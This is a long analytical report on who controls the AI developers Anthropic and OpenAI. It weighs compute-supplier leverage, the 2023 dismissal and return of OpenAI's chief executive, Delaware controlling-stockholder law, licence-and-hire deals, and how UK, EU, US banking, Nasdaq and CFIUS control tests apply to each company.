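Anthropic can leave its contracts with SpaceXAI more easily than its contracts with the cloud companies, but SpaceXAI could also cancel all of them on 90 days' notice from the spring of 2027. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026.

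SpaceX also trains Grok, a competing model. It said in its prospectus that it could use its compute for its own AI or rent some of it to customers such as Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). It therefore has another use for the chips, but taking them back from Anthropic would mean giving up about $37 billion a year, and few other customers could pay that much. SpaceXAI could probably put pressure on Anthropic faster than Google could, even though it has no reported stake in the company and its contract looks less binding.

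#### Anthropic's own data centres

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases equipment in data centres that partners build and manage for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* found that five companies had issued about $15.2 billion in loans for such centres, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

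Outside lenders may weaken the suppliers' power over funding, but they have not removed it. Google has agreed to support the data-centre loans if Fluidstack, which rents the sites, stops paying. If the lenders would not lend without this support, Google could influence whether Anthropic gets a data centre that Google does not own. A regulator should ask the lenders what they would charge without Google's support.

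Anthropic's prospectus does not fully describe these relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared it with the partners' own filings and counted 18 ties, only four of which were named by both sides. For example, Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but did not name it in the prospectus. A regulator should so request contracts from the suppliers as well as the developer.

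### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so most of what outsiders know comes from its suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI's signed contracts at face value, though some amounts are upper limits. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and subtracting Anthropic's minimum commitment leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI.

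On these figures, Oracle has 41% of OpenAI's commitments, Microsoft 34% and Amazon 19%. Regulators can summarise these shares by squaring each one, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. A developer with one supplier scores 1, and a developer with four suppliers with equal shares scores 4. OpenAI scores about 3.1 if its other suppliers count as one.

That score describes the compute OpenAI has arranged for the coming years. OpenAI's past payments show much heavier dependence on Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving its customers, went to Microsoft. OpenAI should become more able to refuse Microsoft's demands as Oracle and Amazon deliver working chips, so a regulator should repeat the calculation as they do.

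Missing cancellation terms are the largest gap in the evidence. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $730.4 billion OpenAI must spend. Its tracker marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is less bound by its contracts, because Anthropic had to describe its terms to sell shares to the public and OpenAI has not yet done so.

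Oracle also depends on OpenAI. All of its $300 billion in the tracker comes from one OpenAI deal. If Oracle stopped delivering, it would have to find another use for data centres on a scale that very few customers need. Microsoft is in a stronger position because it can use spare chips for its own products.

OpenAI's agreements with chip makers are hard to add to these totals because the companies announced them in gigawatts of power instead of dollars. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as the two companies met certain targets. Because AMD offered about a tenth of itself to get the order, the deal is better evidence of OpenAI's bargaining power than of AMD's. OpenAI and Broadcom also announced plans for ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design.

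NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed NVIDIA's systems. Much like Broadcom's notes, this would have tied funding to purchases from NVIDIA. But it was only a letter of intent, so a regulator should rely on whatever the companies later signed.

### Whether several suppliers are safer than one

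The analyst quoted by Morningstar thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. These suppliers compete with each other, so if Google demanded a change of strategy, Anthropic could move some work to a rival such as Amazon, which would welcome the business.

Vaithyanathan, by contrast, argues that OpenAI never became independent of Microsoft, because a disclosed stake and new contract rights replaced exclusive supply. The fastest way to get money and compute is still through the same three or four companies, which can learn a competitor's plans in the ordinary course of supplying it.

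The disagreement depends partly on spare capacity. A second supplier protects a developer only if it can deliver more chips when the first one leaves. In the worked example, Maple's promise of 30 extra units removed most of Birch's leverage, while Maple's existing 30 units did not. During a shortage, having several suppliers may protect a developer little better than having one if their data centres are full.

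A count of cloud companies can also overstate the number of independent sources of computing power. Microsoft and SpaceXAI both rely heavily on NVIDIA's chips, and TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design. A delay at TSMC could affect every supplier at once, which is a serious risk to a developer but not evidence that TSMC directs the developer's policy.

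Suppliers may also want the same thing without having agreed on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn more when developers buy more compute, so all three would have a financial reason to dislike a long pause in training. A developer that owes large minimum payments has a similar reason to keep releasing products. These incentives could affect safety decisions even if no supplier made a demand.

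It still would not identify a controller. In the CFIUS examples, small investors shared control only when they acted as a block, and the same distinction makes sense for suppliers. If Amazon and Google agreed to withhold chips until Anthropic changed a release plan, a regulator could treat them as acting jointly. If each only preferred the same plan, Anthropic's use of several suppliers would still reduce either one's power to impose it.

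The case for diversification is therefore stronger on the question of who controls a developer, provided that alternative suppliers have chips to deliver. Vaithyanathan's argument is more useful to a regulator that wants to know how the whole industry might respond to a shortage or a pause. Such a regulator could require developers to keep enough spare capacity to continue operating if they lost their largest supplier, without deciding whether that supplier controls them.

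## Weighing the power of founders and staff

Even a developer with ample money and chips needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and investors cannot stop those people from resigning. If many of them would follow one person to a rival, that person may have far more power than a list of shareholders suggests. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, then agreed to take him back four days later after most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

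### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the start of that month, the nonprofit that governed OpenAI had six directors. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were executives of the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo came from outside it. The outsiders needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted with them.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, announced on the evening of 19 November that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, signed a public petition threatening to follow Altman unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

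On the morning of 21 November, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return, that Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it.

| Party | Power it used | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Dismissed the chief executive | Make the staff stay |
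| Microsoft | Offered jobs to Altman and the staff | Appoint or remove a director |
| Staff and executives | Threatened to leave together | Keep training models without an employer that had enough chips |
| Altman | Accepted a job elsewhere while negotiating his return | Return without the board's agreement |

The CMA found that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them, because the board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors afterwards, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. The CMA also noted that once the board had agreed in principle to take Altman back, Microsoft gave its views on the new directors only through him, and it found that Microsoft's role in choosing them was not decisive.

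The CMA also accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. This is compatible with its conclusion, because he probably also needed the staff's support. When an outcome depends on several parties, each may be able to block it without being able to bring it about alone. Even the old board kept some bargaining power, since D'Angelo remained a director and Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024.

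### What one crisis can show

The crisis is good evidence of who could choose OpenAI's chief executive that week, and that choice counts as an important decision under most control tests. It is weaker evidence of lasting control, because the staff reversed one decision but did not go on to set budgets or choose products. The CMA opened its inquiry because of the crisis, but over 15 months it also examined how the partnership worked in ordinary times.

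The outcome also depended on circumstances that can change. Microsoft had data centres, a licence to most of OpenAI's technology and a strong interest in keeping the team together, so the staff could have continued similar work there. The board had also not clearly explained the dismissal to Microsoft's chief executive. A board that published a serious, well-documented reason for a dismissal might keep more of its staff. Before using the 2023 result to predict how the next dispute will end, a regulator should check which of these circumstances still hold.

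Directors who remember a crisis may never try to dismiss the chief executive again because they expect a mass resignation, even if nobody threatens one. Emails showing that directors dropped a plan because they expected staff to leave would be better evidence of continuing power than the petition.

### How Delaware law treats a dominant founder

Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's public benefit corporation. The state's courts have often had to decide whether a founder with a minority stake controls a company, usually because the founder has made a deal with it. Judges normally defer to the directors who approved a deal. But if the founder controlled the company, the defendants may have to prove that the negotiations and the price were fair.

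The best-known case concerns a 2018 pay plan that offered Elon Musk, who had 21.9% of Tesla's votes, share options worth up to $55.8 billion. A shareholder challenged the plan, and in *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024), the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled for the shareholder. She found that Musk controlled Tesla at least for the purpose of that deal, but did not decide whether he controlled the company in general.

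Musk's shares helped him, since McCormick estimated that an opponent needed about 71% of the other shares to outvote him. But she gave more weight to his position as chief executive, chair and founder, his ties to the directors, and the way Tesla negotiated. Musk proposed the size of the plan himself. When he later asked for less, he described it as "me negotiating against myself".

Much of this evidence has a counterpart at an AI developer:

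| What McCormick found at Tesla | What to ask at a developer |
|---|---|
| Musk approved all financial plans and hired and dismissed senior managers | Who approves the compute budget and appoints the research leaders? |
| He paused Bitcoin payments after the board had approved them | Has the founder ever reversed a board decision about a model? |
| He asked about 50 Tesla engineers to help him assess Twitter's, and no director objected | Does the founder use the developer's staff for other businesses? |
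| He and three directors who lacked independence from him made up half of the relevant board | Which directors have invested with the founder or are close friends? |
| He changed the timetable or the terms just before six of the ten meetings about his pay | Who decides how long the board has to consider a release, and can the founder change the plan at the last minute? |

McCormick also drew on research about the "superstar CEO", a chief executive whom directors and investors believe to be uniquely valuable. Directors defer to such a person because they fear what would happen if he left, even if that fear is mistaken. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the directors, staff and investors think a founder is irreplaceable, and can leave open whether he is.

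#### Two later rulings

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay plan on 19 December 2025. *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025) reports that the justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty, but agreed that cancelling the options was the wrong remedy. Cancelling them would have left Musk with nothing for six years of completed work. The court awarded $1 in nominal damages instead.

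Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* lists three possible grounds for reversal that the court identified, one of which was rejecting McCormick's broad definition of a controller. The justices reversed on a narrower ground. This left her finding about Musk in place, but a regulator should not cite the appeal as support for it.

Eleven months earlier, the same court had ruled that Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, did not control Oracle's purchase of NetSuite. Ellison held 28.4% of Oracle, more than Musk held of Tesla. As Horvath, Leitzell and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms High Bar for Proving Control by a Minority Stockholder*, Ellison had avoided discussing the purchase with the independent directors who negotiated it, and Oracle's board and managers were willing to disagree with him. The trial judge found that Ellison could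 have controlled the deal but had not.

This differs from the UK and CFIUS tests, which count power a party has never used. The difference makes sense because a Delaware court usually decides who was responsible for a past deal, and a founder who stayed out of the negotiations did not cause any unfairness in them. A safety regulator also has to consider future decisions, and a founder who stayed out of one decision could intervene in the next. The regulator should treat restraint as evidence of how a founder behaves, without assuming the founder has no power.

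#### The one-third floor

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the circumstances in which a court can treat a shareholder as a controller. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder must do one of the following:

- hold a majority of the votes in the election of directors, or of those directors who have most of the board's votes
- have a right to choose directors who hold a majority of the board's votes
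- hold at least a third of those shareholder votes and have managerial authority, which together give it power "functionally equivalent" to a majority holder's

The third test therefore requires more than a one-third stake. An investor with 35% of the votes and no role in management would not meet it, nor would a founder who ran the company but held only 30%. Musk's 21.9% would also have been too small. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law's constitutionality on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026).

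Delaware uses different control thresholds for different purposes, so regulators should not treat the one-third floor as its general definition of control. That floor applies only "for purposes of this section", which deals with conflicts of interest. McCormick pointed out that section 203, which deals with takeovers, presumes control at 20% unless someone proves otherwise.

Scholars disagree about whether the one-third floor restores older law. Pollman and Will (2025) argue in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* that Delaware courts traditionally looked for a majority stake, or a near-majority stake together with actual control of the business. They say judges gradually gave less weight to shares and found control at ever smaller stakes. An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) cites US Supreme Court decisions from the 1930s that refused to rule out control below one-third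 and also considered management roles, financial dependence and contracts.

Both accounts can be accurate, since the first concerns Delaware law on shareholders' duties and the second draws on federal regulation. The older federal approach is closer to an AI regulator's task, because a developer's founder may have few votes but great authority over its research. The floor is more predictable, which matters more when a finding can lead to a lawsuit.

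Even without a floor, a regulator would need evidence about individual directors, because a founder's fame and forceful personality are not enough to show that directors lack independence. In November 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over a founder's influence at the advertising company The Trade Desk. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court's Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit*, the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing that the directors were unable to exercise independent judgement.

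### When the people move and the company stays

In a licence-and-hire deal, investors keep their shares in a company while its most important people go to work for another company. The best-documented example is Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.

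The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the other terms. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and increased its credit line. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It agreed that some of the people it had hired would provide technical support to Inflection for a time, which suggests how much know-how had left with them.

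#### Why the UK treated the hiring as a merger

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have got by hiring people and buying assets separately, and whether Inflection's work could continue inside Microsoft. It concluded that the team and its know-how were enough by themselves to count as an enterprise, because AI technology soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it. The licence strengthened that conclusion.

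Microsoft argued that employees had decided individually to resign, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting job offers. It said that Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to others, while Inflection's former staff now worked on Microsoft's Copilot. It said the licence was meant to let the former staff use what they knew without being sued.

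These arguments show that Microsoft did not control Inflection itself, but the CMA's finding was about the activities that had moved to Microsoft. The payment for giving up legal claims is particularly hard to explain as ordinary recruitment, because an employer filling a few vacancies does not usually pay the shareholders of its new staff's former company.

The deal also met the UK's 25% share-of-supply test for chatbots, partly because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. It did so on the ground that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which was not a party to the deal.

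The CMA then cleared the deal because it did not expect much harm to competition. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot use and had failed to keep growing. Rivals could easily copy its features, and Inflection's service for businesses had barely started. The clearance therefore doesn't weaken the finding that a team can be a business.

Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision* reports a lawyer's worry that many companies would now have to assess whether hiring staff could count as a merger. That would be a serious burden if it applied to every group of engineers who changed jobs. Regulators could limit it by looking for deals that, as in the Inflection case, combine hiring most of the core team with a licence and a payment to the old company.

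#### Brazil and the later deals

On 13 May 2026 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, used its discretionary power over smaller deals to give Microsoft and Inflection 30 days to notify their deal. Much like the CMA, it reasoned that an AI start-up's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled people, so taking both can have the same economic logic as buying the company. Microsoft had filed by 24 June (Baumert, 2026, *Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review*).

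CADE dropped a similar case about Google and the chatbot company Character.AI on the same day in May. It saw reasons to review that deal but considered how much time had passed and whether a late review would still be useful. It warned that the decision did not mean it would automatically approve similar deals. It also opened investigations into Google's deals with Hume AI and with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools.

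In July 2025, Google licensed technology from Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some researchers. Most of the staff stayed, and another company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business. This makes the deal harder to classify than the Inflection deal. Google may have acquired the important part of the business if only the people who left could develop the technology, but the deal looks more like recruitment if the remaining staff could continue the work.

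NVIDIA also used this method in December 2025, when it licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder. Vaithyanathan reports that the US Senate has sought information from NVIDIA because of concerns about competition, but such a request is not a finding that NVIDIA acquired control.

These deals create a problem for safety regulators that merger review may not solve. A developer that has lost its team may still own a powerful model and be legally responsible for it, while the people who could fix a dangerous fault work for another company. The regulator should ask who can still repair or withdraw the old models, as well as who now employs the researchers.

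### Signs that a founder or team has real power

The regulator can begin by finding out who could recruit the research team. A credible recruiter needs enough chips, money for salaries, and the right to use the technology the team knows. Microsoft already had a licence from OpenAI in 2023 but had to negotiate one with Inflection. If a rival has no licence, researchers can still bring it their general skills, but they cannot lawfully bring the developer's weights or secret code.

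Next, the regulator should ask whether key staff would follow one person. Useful evidence includes who recruited them, whether they have changed employers together before, and what happened when other leaders left. Interviews should be confidential, because few employees will say in front of their manager that they would not follow him. A petition is helpful but can exaggerate loyalty, since people may sign because their colleagues have.

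A team's power depends more on how many of its members the developer needs than on the team's size. Suppose 40 people at Alder know how to run its largest training jobs, and the work requires at least 25 of those people. Any 16 of them could stop the next model by leaving, even if Alder has 2,000 employees. If Alder could quickly hire 10 qualified replacements, 26 would have to leave. A regulator could test such estimates against what happened when team members were ill or resigned.

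Contracts can make it slower or more expensive for employees to leave. Notice periods give the developer time to train replacements, and employees who leave forfeit shares they have not yet earned, though a rich rival can compensate them. California bars most clauses that stop people from joining a competitor, while English courts can enforce reasonable ones. Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, but that stock carries no right to profits, so they lose votes rather than money. The regulator should also check whether a lender, customer or supplier can end its contract if a named founder leaves, which would make dismissing that founder even more expensive.

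### Whether staff can count as a controller

A workforce seems unlikely to control a company. Hundreds of employees disagree about strategy, and they cannot pass a budget or sign a contract as a group. Threatening to resign puts their own jobs and shares at risk, so they cannot do it in every dispute. The CFIUS rules and section 144 treat separate shareholders as a group only if they have some arrangement to act together, and the Delaware test also requires the group to hold shares. OpenAI's staff had no votes in the nonprofit that dismissed Altman.

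Employees can block a decision that most of them oppose even without a common strategy. OpenAI's staff organised a threat that the board could not ignore in only three days. EU merger law can treat a lasting power to block strategic decisions as control, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the staff's power just because they could only block decisions.

A regulator would have difficulty showing that such a veto lasts and covers more than one subject. OpenAI's staff united around a popular chief executive, but they might have split over a product launch or a safety rule. The petition shows that they arranged to act together in one dispute, which ended when they got most of what they wanted. On that evidence, a regulator could reasonably find that staff had a veto over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, but not that they controlled OpenAI.

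Altman held much of the power in that dispute because the staff were demanding his return. A regulator should therefore identify the person employees would follow and examine whether that person controls the developer, counting the employees' loyalty as one source of power. It should also ask when employees would refuse to follow. If researchers would resign rather than help release a model they considered dangerous, they limit the founder's power over the decision that matters most for safety.

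If a regulator found that the staff have a veto, it would have no obvious party to supervise, and it could hardly forbid people to resign. It could instead require the developer to keep enough trained people and written procedures to secure, repair and withdraw its models after a mass departure.

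## Comparing what the tests say about Anthropic and OpenAI

A regulator that cannot supervise a whole workforce still has to decide whether a trust, a group of founders, an investor or a supplier controls the developer. The answer depends heavily on which test the regulator uses, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes changed slightly when Anthropic went public. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the final figures from the prospectus as 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, compared with earlier projections of 14.7% and 13.7%. These percentages leave out 147 million extra shares that Anthropic then sold through its underwriters. With those shares included, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are about 14.4% of the company and Google's 1.77 billion are about 13.2%. Both companies hold only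 Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes.

In the two results tables, "Official" marks an authority's conclusion, and "Company" marks a company's own statement. "Applied" marks the most likely result of applying the rule to public facts. No authority has confirmed the "Applied" results.

### Anthropic

| Test | Trust | Founders' company | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq "controlled company" | Applied: possible, because it elects four of seven directors | Company: Anthropic is a controlled company. Applied: probably because of the founders' 50.1% | Applied: no | Applied: no |
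| UK merger law | Applied: probably de facto control | Applied: controlling interest | Applied: material influence possible but unproven | Official, 2024: no material influence. Applied: possible since then but unproven |
| EU merger law | Applied: probably sole control | Applied: probably no control | Applied: probably no control | Applied: probably no control |
| US banking law | Applied: control | Applied: control | Applied: presumption of no control if Class N is non-voting, presumption of control if not | Applied: the same as Amazon |
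| Delaware conflict-of-interest law | Applied: controlling stockholder | Applied: controlling stockholder | Applied: no | Applied: no |
| CFIUS list, with no legal force here | Applied: control | Applied: control | Applied: unknown without the full contracts | Applied: unknown without the full contracts |

#### The stock-exchange label

Under Nasdaq's rules, a listed company is a "controlled company" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors. A controlled company may do without some protections that Nasdaq normally requires, such as a majority of independent directors. The label is mainly a warning to investors that they may lack those protections.

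Anthropic used the label on the cover of its October filing but did not name the holder there. The most likely basis is the founders' company, because its 50.1% vote applies to the election of every director the trust does not choose. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that these elections fill only three of the seven seats. The founders can win all three seats and their directors can still be outvoted four to three on the board.

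A regulator could also count seats instead of votes. The trust elects four of the seven directors, or 57%, so it arguably holds most of the power to elect the board. Nasdaq's definition works best when the same shareholders elect every director, and at Anthropic they don't. A regulator could settle the matter by asking whether Anthropic would keep the label if the founders' Class F share ended. If it would, the label must depend on the trust.

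#### Why banking law leads to the trust

Under banking law, anyone who controls the election of most of a company's directors controls the company. The trust therefore has control, whatever the founders' share of the general vote. The founders' company also has control under a separate test, because it owns all of Class F and 25% of any class of voting shares is enough.

Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If somebody outside the trust can refuse its candidate, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats and may not control the election of a majority. A regulator should find out whose approval is needed. The trust would probably still have control under the 25% route, since it holds the only Class T share, which carries the right to vote for directors.

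If legislators copied the Federal Reserve's presumptions into an AI statute, Anthropic's trust could also argue that its Class T share doesn't count under them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.32 Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) generally excludes shares that a company holds in a fiduciary capacity, for example as a trustee. Shares in a bank do count if the trustee alone decides how to vote them, but Anthropic isn't a bank. The trust's power over the board would probably still make it a controller, because that test is in the statute itself rather than the presumptions. Legislators could remove the doubt by extending the exception for banks to AI developers.

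#### Why Amazon and Google may escape the banking presumptions

The presumptions about business relationships apply only to an investor with at least 5% of a voting class. If Class N counts as non-voting, Amazon and Google have 0%. In that case, Amazon could supply every chip Anthropic uses without those sales creating a presumption of control.

The presumptions that don't depend on votes are unlikely to apply to Amazon or Google either. Both own far less than a third of Anthropic's equity. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon would hold only 23.6% even if it converted all its convertible notes into shares. Neither company appears to consolidate Anthropic in its accounts. A company that did would add Anthropic's revenue and costs to its own instead of recording gains on the shares. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly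 from Anthropic, and Google's parent has reported a $117 billion gain on its stake. The remaining presumption, about management contracts, would apply if a supply contract gave Amazon or Google significant influence over Anthropic's core business decisions.

This escape may fail because Class N can turn into voting stock. The Federal Reserve counts the votes that shares would gain on a sale unless the holder can sell them only in certain ways, such as through a widespread public offering. Anthropic's cover page says that Class N generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, and it mentions no limits on how holders can sell. If the charter has none either, the Federal Reserve might already treat the shares as voting stock.

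The result would then reverse. Amazon, Google, Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund and the other buyers in the November private sale hold at least 4.7 billion Class N shares, so there are at most about 8.7 billion Class A shares. The Federal Reserve would assume that the investor under review converts and nobody else does:

| Investor | Shares after conversion | Share of Class A |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.77 billion | At least 17% |
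| Amazon | 1.94 billion | At least 18% |
| Amazon, with all its notes | 3.48 billion | At least 29% |

An investor with 15% of a voting class is presumed to control the company if it also accounts for at least 2% of the company's expenses or revenue. Amazon and Google almost certainly account for that much. If the notes counted too, Amazon would pass the statute's 25% threshold and could not rebut the finding of control.

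A good argument against counting the notes is that they can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon could have waived that cap for the offering but chose not to. A waiver therefore doesn't explain how Amazon came to own more than 12%, so a regulator should ask how the agreement counts the shares.

#### Whether UK material influence could reach them

Under UK law, a commercial agreement can give a company material influence, so the law doesn't depend on votes in the same way. The CMA decided in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, and it never decided whether Amazon did.

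Anthropic has since come to depend more on the cloud companies for sales. Their online marketplaces, where customers can buy Claude through an existing cloud account, brought in 32% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The cloud companies take a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms. A cloud company could therefore put pressure on Anthropic through its revenue as well as its access to computing power. But the 44% covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft together, and many customers would presumably buy Claude some other way if one marketplace dropped it.

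In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the three companies as at once its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, and warns of conflicts of interest. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the stakes create the kind of deep conflict that worried regulators. A conflict of interest gives Amazon a motive to influence Anthropic, but the CMA would also need evidence that Amazon was able to do so.

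Anthropic's finances make that harder to show. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, on top of the $131 billion it held in October. Google also lost some leverage by taking part in the sales, because it can no longer withhold the $10 billion it paid. AMD gave up similar leverage from $2.5 billion it had promised to invest as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

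The CMA could still claim jurisdiction over Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic, but probably not because of their shares, which are below 15% and carry no ordinary votes. The best evidence would be a plan that Anthropic dropped because one of them objected, such as an offer to move marketplace customers to direct contracts. For Google, the CMA would also have to explain what had changed since 2024. It normally has four months after a completed deal becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, so the deadline for Google's November purchase is about 20 March 2027. That purchase would be hard to build a case on because it reduced Google's power over Anthropic's funding.

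### OpenAI

| Test | Foundation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq "controlled company" | Applied: probably, if OpenAI lists its shares | Applied: no |
| UK merger law | Applied: at least de facto control | Company: material influence since 2019. Official, 2025: no de facto control under the earlier structure |
| EU merger law | Applied: probably sole control | Official, 2024: no lasting control under the earlier structure |
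| US banking law | Applied: control | Applied: control if it has at least 25% of a voting class |
| Delaware conflict-of-interest law | Applied: controlling stockholder | Applied: no, with 27% |
| CFIUS list, with no legal force here | Applied: control | Applied: probably control under the earlier structure, unknown now |

The Foundation's column is easy to fill in because the Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors. The entries in Microsoft's column depend on what rights its shares carry and how many shares it still holds.

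#### What a 27% stake means

Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring in October 2025. Under banking law, it would count as a controller if its shares carry the right to vote for directors and it still holds at least 25% of that class of shares.

The first condition may not be met, because Microsoft's shares would count as non-voting if only the Foundation can vote for directors. Microsoft's 27% stake would then be below the one-third limit on total equity. One clause in OpenAI's charter could therefore determine whether Microsoft has control or faces no presumption of control from ownership alone.

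The second condition depends on later share sales. If Microsoft bought no more shares, its 27% stake would fall to 25% once OpenAI issued new shares equal to just 8% of the old total. SoftBank alone agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, so Microsoft may already have fallen below 25%. But the condition applies to Microsoft's share of its own class of stock, which could be larger. If the Foundation's 26% were in a different class, Microsoft's 27% would be about 36% of the remaining 74%.

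Falling below 25% would not help Microsoft much if its shares carry votes. Microsoft has received most of what OpenAI spends on serving customers, and with that much business between them, it would be presumed to control OpenAI with as little as 5% of a voting class. The main difference from holding 25% is that Microsoft could try to rebut the presumption.

The answer would probably be different under UK law. The usual 25% guide to material influence is based on the power to block special resolutions in a British company. OpenAI's public benefit corporation is incorporated in Delaware, which normally requires only a majority of the votes to change a charter or approve a merger. The CMA would therefore have to read OpenAI's charter to learn what a holder of 27% of the votes could block.

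The CMA found no de facto control under the earlier structure and has not assessed this stake. Because the Foundation chooses the directors, 27% of the other votes would be a weak basis for finding that Microsoft determines policy. The most likely UK result is still a high degree of material influence.

### Borrowing the CFIUS list for American investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, so the CFIUS definition of control does not legally apply to their investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. It is still useful as a thought exercise because it covers vetoes and contracts that several of the other tests leave out.

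In the regulation's example, a fund with 7% of the votes controlled a company because it could end the company's significant contracts with others. A right for Amazon to end its own supply contract with Anthropic would be different, because the regulation concerns decisions "by the entity" about its contracts. Amazon could only stop selling its own service, which ordinary sellers can often do without controlling their customers.

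Amazon would have power over an important matter if it could stop Anthropic from signing with another cloud company or decide who sees Anthropic's technical information. Access to Anthropic's marketplace prices is a much weaker right, because it gives Amazon information but no say in any decision. The FTC found that some cloud partners had consultation rights, which also fall short of a power to decide.

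Microsoft comes closer to controlling OpenAI. OpenAI told the CMA in 2024 that Microsoft had a right it could use to gain influence over the restructuring, and the CMA found that the two companies' contracts contained consent provisions. Reorganisations, new lines of business and significant contracts are all on the CFIUS list. If Microsoft could refuse consent to any of these, it probably controlled OpenAI under the CFIUS definition at the time the CMA found that it did not under UK law. The public version of the CMA's decision omits the exact terms, and the restructuring may have removed some of them.

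### Why the tests disagree

| Test | What it measures | Lowest threshold | Can several parties have control? | Do contracts count without votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq "controlled company" | Votes for directors | More than 50% | Only as a group | No |
| UK merger law | Influence over the company's policy | Material influence | Yes, at different levels | Yes |
| EU merger law | Power over strategic commercial decisions | Decisive influence | Yes, if they have to agree | Seldom |
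| US banking law | Power over management or policies | A controlling influence, which can arise from 5% of a voting class plus other ties | Yes | Mainly management contracts |
| Delaware conflict-of-interest law | Votes and the choice of directors | One-third of the votes plus managerial authority | Yes | Only a right to choose directors |
| CFIUS | Power over important matters | No minimum stake | Yes | Yes |

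#### Different objects

The founders' company has a controlling interest under UK law but probably no control under EU law, because the two tests measure different things. A UK regulator can find a controlling interest by counting votes at shareholder meetings. The European Commission would look at who decides the budget, the business plan and the choice of senior managers. At Anthropic, the board makes those decisions, and the trust elects most of its members.

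The merger-law results for the trust and the founders' company are also more hypothetical than the others. Neither appears to run another business that could merge with Anthropic, so a competition authority would have little reason to examine either one.

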